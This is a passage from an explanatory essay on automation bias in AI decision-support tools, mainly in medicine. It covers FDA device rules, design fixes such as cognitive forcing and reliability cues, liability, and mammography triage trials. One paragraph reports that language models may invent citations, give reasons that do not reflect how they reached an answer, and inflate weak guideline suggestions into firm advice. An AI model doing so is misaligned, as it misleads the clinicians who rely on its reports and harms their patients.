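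A flag also depends on a threshold, and setting one requires a judgment about which mistake is worse, as with a cut-off for withholding t-PA. The person answering the phone never sees this judgment. If the hotline's model flags callers whose risk of violence is above 30%, she cannot distinguish a caller at 29% from one at 1%, because neither gets a flag. A score would show her the difference, but she or her employer would then have to choose a threshold.

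An employer can turn any description a tool gives into an order by adding a rule about how to act on it. Adam and colleagues point out that some courts already map risk scores to recommended actions in pretrial release decisions, as Kentucky did. German banks did something similar in practice by refusing loans to nearly everyone with a low SCHUFA score.

Withholding a recommendation also has a cost when the recommendation would have been right. For a yes-or-no decision, the user's accuracy with the tool is

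a + w(q − a)

where a is her accuracy alone, q is the tool's accuracy, and w is how often she switches to the tool's answer when the two disagree. This assumes that she switches equally often whether the tool is right or wrong. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on her own:

| Tool's accuracy | She switches in 80% of disagreements | She switches in 30% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 76% |
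| 60% | 62% | 67% |

If a format only weakens the tool's influence, she loses ten points with the good tool and gains five with the bad one. To improve her decisions with a good tool, the format has to make her resist wrong advice more than right advice.

The hotline experiment gives mixed evidence. Clinicians followed the even-handed model's flags to some extent (an odds ratio of 1.57) but ignored the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged so many calls. The other participants did not detectably follow either model's flags, so they were protected from bad advice but apparently gained little from good advice. The study did not score individual decisions as right or wrong, so it cannot show which format led to better decisions overall.

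### Where US device law draws the line

US law uses a related distinction to decide which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces it to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress exempted some decision-support software. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
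2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The third criterion does not require more than one recommendation. But in 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted it to exclude software that gave a specific output or directive. The agency reasoned that a single answer was more likely than a list to cause automation bias, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022). The FDA also counted advice to do nothing as specific. MedTech Dive reported that the guidance brought several risk-scoring tools under FDA oversight, including software that predicts sepsis or stroke.

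The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. It still interprets the third criterion to exclude specific outputs, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements, a policy lawyers call enforcement discretion. The FDA now addresses automation bias and time pressure under the fourth criterion, because a professional who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and only deletes a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

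The agency illustrates the new policy with pairs of similar products:

| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate actively | Change that would bring it under active oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a particular antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
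| Proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

The legal line between regulated and unregulated software differs from the line between descriptive and prescriptive outputs. A ranked list of chemotherapy drugs proposes treatments but can fall outside regulation entirely. A cardiovascular risk score names no treatment, yet it escapes regulation only through enforcement discretion. Software that analyses an image is a device even if it just lists possible diagnoses, so a bleed detector would be a device whatever form its output took. A tool that used a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to recommend whether to start a particular drug would also be a device, because its output is specific and urgent. It would still be a device if it gave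 an alarm about a possible stroke instead of the recommendation.

Industry critics argued that the FDA had gone beyond the statute. Bradley Thompson, a lawyer, told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that Congress had put no adjective before "recommendation" that would support the agency's reading. Jeffrey Senger, a former acting chief counsel at the FDA, said that all decision support is automation, so an objection to automation bias would apply to all of it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the current chairman of the Senate health committee among those who thought the 2022 conditions unnecessary.

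All decision support may carry some risk of automation bias, but the FDA could still reasonably regulate the kinds that carry the most, so Senger's objection is weaker than it seems. Sidley made a more practical objection, that padding a list of diagnoses can do harm. If the software gives one diagnosis a 97% probability, adding two remote possibilities to avoid regulation gives the doctor more to read and perhaps more to test for. The 2026 revision removes much of this problem by letting software offer a single diagnosis or treatment, which Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* calls one of the revision's more important changes. However, the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so a developer has to judge whether the alternatives are remote enough to omit, and the agency could later disagree.

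Other critics think the exemption is too easy to claim for language models. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on misdiagnosis with a focus on children, argues that such models fail the fourth criterion if regulators take it seriously. The reasons a model gives are also generated outputs and may not reflect how it reached its answer. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim, and a doctor can discover this only by reading each source. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* warns that a model may turn a guideline's weak, conditional suggestion into firm advice. The doctor might then think she was reading a summary when she was reading a recommendation that no expert panel had made.

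### Judging directiveness by substance

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposes rating the risk of devices that use generative AI partly by how far they direct the user. This is closer to the distinction in the hotline experiment. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the scale has four levels: information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A cardiovascular risk score is at the first level, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is at the second. Another scale rates how much harm a wrong output could do.

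Careful wording alone would not move a product down the scale. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that a chat can start by informing the user and end up directing action, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole.

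The agency is also considering a higher risk rating for some outputs that don't tell users what to do, such as measurements and laboratory test results, because users often cannot verify them. This fits the mammography evidence better than a rule based only on wording would. For example, a doctor who has no other way to measure potassium will act on the reported level even if it comes with no recommendation.

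The FDA stressed in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not even draft guidance, and comments closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that formal policy could be months or years away, and that the FDA paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices.

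### Making users think before they accept an answer

A designer can keep the recommendation but add a step that interrupts quick acceptance, an approach called cognitive forcing. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some recorded their own answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who got the suggestion and an explanation immediately, though they still followed some.

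Users who record an answer first have their own view to compare with the tool's. The main drawback is the effort this takes. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people who most need these designs may benefit least from them.

Order may also matter less if the tool points out disagreements. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, an AI gave its diagnosis either before or after theirs, then wrote a comparison of the two. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources, accuracy was 75%. However, this trial measured accuracy across ordinary use, while Buçinca and colleagues looked specifically at what people did with wrong suggestions.

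In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change, which he called "evaluative AI". The user proposes a possible answer, and the tool shows evidence for and against it without making a recommendation. A radiologist who suspects that a bright spot is a harmless calcification could ask which features fit that reading and which fit a bleed. Miller argues that people who receive a recommendation either accept or reject it, and get little help with weighing alternatives.

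Miller's paper was conceptual, but Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of the idea in 2024. Participants who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions than those who got recommendations, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They also rejected good advice slightly more often. The design is weak against omission errors, because a radiologist who never suspects a bleed will not ask about one. A hospital would still need something to flag it. The tool's evidence can also amount to a recommendation, for instance if it lists five points in favour of one option and one against.

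A tool can also question the user. Danry and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge short arguments, some of them logically flawed. An AI either explained whether the conclusion followed from the reasons or asked about the same point, for example whether one person's experience is enough to support a general claim. People who were asked questions recognised flawed arguments more accurately than those who were given explanations. A question leaves the user to work out the answer herself, but it still directs her attention. If the radiologist's tool asks about the wrong part of the scan, she may focus there and miss the bleed.

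### Explanations that users can check

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation so that users can spot mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works in a randomised study of 457 US hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. An AI gave a score for each condition. Some of its predictions were systematically biased, for example by rating pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray showing which regions had influenced the model.

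Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Sound predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance. The biased outputs were scores, so a descriptive format did not protect these clinicians either.

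The overlays probably failed because they showed which parts of the image the model relied on, but not whether relying on them was justified. Zeiser cites the same criticism of heat maps and adds that users have to supply the reasons themselves. A clinician who sees colour over the lower lung can easily think of a reason why pneumonia might show there, so the overlay makes a wrong answer seem better supported.

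Explanations help more when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and an AI that suggested the exit. Highlighting the AI's route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit in hard mazes, because they could follow the route and see where it crossed a wall. It made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve quickly anyway. Most medical answers can't be checked this way, although a citation to a specific sentence in a patient's record comes close.

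Radiologists using a language model also did best when it explained its reasoning step by step. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which this format led to the most accurate diagnoses and the most appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This casts doubt on the FDA's 2022 assumption that lists are safer than single answers. A list may look thorough even when it leaves out the right diagnosis, while a step such as "the lesion has a smooth edge" gives the radiologist a specific feature to check.

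The steps can be useful even if they do not show how the model reached its answer. A radiologist can check whether the edge is smooth, whether or not the model relied on it. The objection is more serious when she cannot check the steps, because a fluent account then makes the answer more convincing without giving her a way to test it.

### Telling users when to be careful

A tool can also show how likely its advice is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such cues with 72 physicians who had previously been trained in AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a colour for each case. Red meant the recommendation was less reliable than usual,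 and orange meant it was more reliable.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher. This gain is useful because the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues found that training alone did not prevent harm from planted errors. Physicians received the cues together, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure or the colours produced most of the gain. The effect on those who read the advice may be larger than the average, because consulting ChatGPT was optional. In the 2025 trial, only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

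The colours require a separate process that can recognise errors, and their usefulness depends on how common errors are. Suppose a signal turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about 89% of red signals mark a real error. If only 50 in 1,000 are wrong, 135 recommendations turn red and only 40 of those (about 30%) are errors. Doctors might soon learn to ignore red signals. The signal would still be worth having, because a doctor who checked those 135 cases carefully could find 40 of the 50 errors. But the other ten would carry the reassuring colour, and the doctor would be less likely to catch them than without a signal.

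### Whether a descriptive format protects the vendor

A vendor may still be liable when its tool only informs. A patient can't claim that the vendor gave bad advice, but can claim that the tool described the patient wrongly. If a detector fails to mark a bleed, the patient does not need to show that it recommended t-PA. A false description may even be easier to prove than bad advice, since a later scan can show the blood, while experts can disagree about whether a treatment was reasonable.

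A descriptive format helps the vendor more where liability depends on how much the user was left to decide, as it does in the English Taskforce's view of developers and the agency theory in *Mobley v. Workday*. But a court can consider what customers did with the output, whatever the vendor calls it, as the CJEU did with SCHUFA's scores. The EU's new product-liability rules apply to software whether its output is a score or an instruction. So a vendor that calls its product informational, while advertising how much time users will save by trusting it, should not expect much protection.

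Software that the Cures Act exempts from FDA regulation can still face lawsuits, and the exemption may deprive its vendor of a defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many claims under state law, and software that is not a device cannot receive that approval. The loss is small in practice, because most AI devices reach the market through a lighter process that usually does not block such claims. Enforcement discretion gives the vendor even less protection. The software is still legally a device, and a patient can sue even though the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules.

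Groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Under the discussion paper, the company selling a finished device is already expected to prove that it is safe, even if the underlying model comes from someone else. A stricter rule could lead to better testing before a product reaches the hospital, but the courts and the contract between the hospital and the developer would still determine who compensates a patient after a mistake.

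## Should a human still decide when the tool is more accurate?

Planted errors, forcing steps and checkable explanations are meant to help users catch a tool's mistakes. But if the tool makes far fewer mistakes than its user, she will usually be wrong when she disagrees with it. Patients might then be better off if she always deferred to the tool, or if she weren't asked to review its results at all.

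### Doctors against software

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that together take a short description of a patient, ask questions, order tests and name a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing Than Real Doctors*, the system was right in 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

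These physicians worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams, whom the study did not include, usually handle cases this hard. The cases were also written simulations. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that if a record lacked a test result, a program could supply one that nobody had observed in the patient. The study measured whether the diagnosis was correct, not whether patients recovered. It is strong evidence that the system diagnoses better from records than a lone generalist, but weaker evidence about replacing a hospital's whole process.

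Giving doctors the software may close only part of the gap. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors scored 74% without a chatbot and 76% with one, while the chatbot alone scored 92%. Doctors often dismissed its valid suggestions, and many typed short questions instead of giving it the full case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial in which an AI compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's, the AI alone scored 90% and the clinicians it helped scored 82% to 85%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

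### Why a team can do worse than its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative g means the human-AI team did worse.

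| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks such as writing or making images | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the person and the AI would disagree on about 48 reviews in 100, and the AI would be right on about 33 of those. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would then score 88%, while someone who could not tell would do best to follow the AI every time and score 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the tool at a task are also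 bad at judging when to trust it. When the researchers who ran the hotel-review experiment used pictures of birds instead, people alone (81%) beat the AI (73%), and together they reached 90%.

Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Newer evidence is no more favourable to teams. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments might explain this.

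Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic about teams. Only ten of the 74 papers behind it included conditions where participants learned whether they had been right, so most participants couldn't learn when to trust the AI. When people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, teams tended to beat the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = 0.30, though this could be chance). With explanations but no feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). No experiment varied only the feedback, so this is just a promising lead. Many professionals also work without prompt feedback. A recruiter never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, so the pessimistic result may still apply to her.

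### Dividing the cases

People and software can also share the work by case. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to a version in which software decided how much human attention each mammogram got. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, described in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, used the same version of the same software but gave it more authority:

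| Risk score from the software | Sweden | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One radiologist | No radiologist; the software reports the scan as normal |
| 8–9 | One radiologist, with suspicious areas marked | Two radiologists, with AI support |
| 10 | Two radiologists, with suspicious areas marked | Two radiologists, with AI support |

In a Swedish study, radiologists were told to recall women with the highest 1% of risk scores for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before switching on the software's marks. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the standard group, and did 44.2% fewer readings with AI support.

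Finding more cancers at screening helps most if fewer appear later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase with AI support. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

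This trial is the best evidence that a hospital can safely replace some human work with software, because researchers followed real patients for two years. But a radiologist still decided every woman's case. The trial did not test the software alone, so it cannot show whether the single radiologist improved on it.

### What a human decider could add

A tool learns from past cases and may fail on ones that differ from them, such as scans from a new machine or patients with a rare condition. High average accuracy can hide these failures. Suppose doctors are wrong about 5% of patients, with or without an unusual condition, while a tool is wrong about 40% of patients with the condition and 0.5% of the rest. Among 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the condition, the doctors would make 500 mistakes and the tool 129. But among the 200 with the condition, the tool would make 80 mistakes and the doctors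 ten.

If the hospital can identify those 200 cases in advance, it should send them to a doctor, but that doesn't justify having a doctor decide the other 9,800. People also don't always handle unfamiliar cases better than the tool does. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams failed to beat the AI alone on three hard tasks, even with examples unlike its training data. This argument for having a human decide gets weaker as tools improve, provided they improve on unusual cases and not just on average.

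Errors can also spread further when one tool replaces many people. A detector's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one radiologist's patients, much as Horizon's faults reached Post Office branches across the country. As with discrimination, someone who compares results across many cases is more likely to notice the problem than someone using the tool on one case at a time. Greater accuracy makes these errors rarer, but each may last longer because people have less reason to look for it.

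People who receive a wrong decision need a way to contest it, and greater accuracy can make that harder. Suppose half of the people whom a benefits tool wrongly refuses file an appeal, as do 5% of those it rightly refuses. If 1% of the refusals are wrong, about 9% of appeals are justified. If only 0.1% are wrong, about 1% of appeals are justified. An official who has just rejected 99 hopeless appeals may not read the hundredth carefully. However accurate the tool becomes, a person with time to reopen cases is still needed, but that person does not have to make the original decision.

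Accuracy also matters little where there is no single right answer. A better detector gives a stroke patient's doctor a more reliable probability of a bleed, but treatment also depends on how much risk of death the patient would accept for a better chance of walking again. The patient should make that choice if he can. A public body can openly set rules that have to cover everyone, such as the cut-off for recalling women after a mammogram. Having a radiologist approve each result adds little to either choice.

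Finally, people want someone to answer for a mistake. A doctor who could have caught the mistake can explain what she did and why. If she had no realistic chance of catching it, she can apologise, but only the organisation that chose the tool can pay compensation and change the procedure. Greater accuracy does not remove the need for someone to answer, but it makes the individual reviewer less suited to that role.

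### What a human decider costs

If a tool alone correctly diagnoses 90 patients in 100 and doctors using it correctly diagnose 85, a hospital that insists on doctors deciding accepts five extra wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. The public may barely notice them, because a doctor's mistaken override looks like an ordinary medical error, while a death after software acted alone would probably make the news. Having doctors make the final decision can still be worthwhile when the tool is less accurate.

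The reviewer's own position also gets worse as the tool improves. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, the tool is right about 96% of the time. She should therefore almost always agree with it, but then her signature is hardly a safeguard and does little except give patients and courts someone to blame. Her employer would also be paying for time she could spend on cases where she makes a difference, and breast radiologists are scarce in many countries.

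### Three ways to allocate the decision

| Arrangement | Who should answer for errors | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides with the tool's advice | The professional for her judgment, her employer for her working conditions, the maker for defects | The team beats both the person and the tool alone, or the decision depends on values or facts the tool lacks |
| The tool decides routine cases and refers the rest | The organisation for the cut-off and the cases the tool decides; the professional for those she receives | A trial in ordinary use, with follow-up of the people the tool cleared |
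| The tool decides and its operator accepts liability | The operator, without proof of fault | The tool alone beats the best available human process, including for unusual groups, and people can appeal |

Most organisations that keep a human decision-maker have never tested whether that person's final decisions are better than the tool's. They compare how staff perform with and without the tool, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using a tool can do better than people without it and still do worse than the tool alone. A hospital could check this at little expense by recording what the tool would have decided in each case, then comparing its accuracy with that of the final decisions once the true diagnoses are known.

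The Spanish trial tested the second arrangement. Each of its 31,301 women had her mammograms assessed both by two unaided radiologists and by the AI-led process. The software cleared 19,917 women without a radiologist, which cut the number of readings by 63.6%. The AI-led process found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard process. The AI-led process also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, or roughly 220 more, which was too large an increase to meet the trial's own standard for recalls.

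The standard process found eleven cancers in women whom the software had cleared. That is about one in 1,800 cleared scans, so a hospital that reread a few hundred of them each year would usually find none. It would need to follow cleared women through a cancer registry instead. The Spanish design could not do this because radiologists had also read every scan, so it may have missed cancers that neither process detected.

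Which cases to automate depends on which mistake does more harm. A health insurer can let software approve treatment and send refusals to a doctor, as California's law allows, because a wrong approval seldom hurts the patient. In cancer screening, a wrong all-clear is the more dangerous mistake. Some designs therefore let the software decide only when its confidence is high. Health Imaging describes a mammography system, tested on about 1.2 million past examinations, that refers the other scans to a radiologist. This protects patients when the software's confidence is low, but not when it makes a mistake with high confidence, as happened with the 11 cancers in Spain.

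Under the third arrangement, the hospital or company that runs the tool would promise to compensate anyone it harmed. An NHS trust may already owe its patients a duty it cannot delegate, but it is doubtful whether that duty covers an error that involved no carelessness. A promise would settle this. It would also show how confident the operator is in the tool. If a tool wrongly clears one patient in 2,000 and the average payment is £100,000, the promise costs £50 per patient, so automating pays only if it saves more than that. But an operator that pays for missed cancers and not for needless recalls has an incentive to recall too many healthy women, so someone else would have to monitor how many it recalls.

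In medicine, there is still little evidence for letting the tool decide alone. AuntMinnie reports that AI alone matched two radiologists in another Swedish screening study, which makes mammography a better candidate than the hard diagnoses in Microsoft's simulations. For decisions about jobs or credit, Article 22 of the EU's GDPR would also require a legal basis for leaving the person out. Accepting liability would not provide that basis, and compensation would not give rejected applicants the explanation or review that the law entitles them to.
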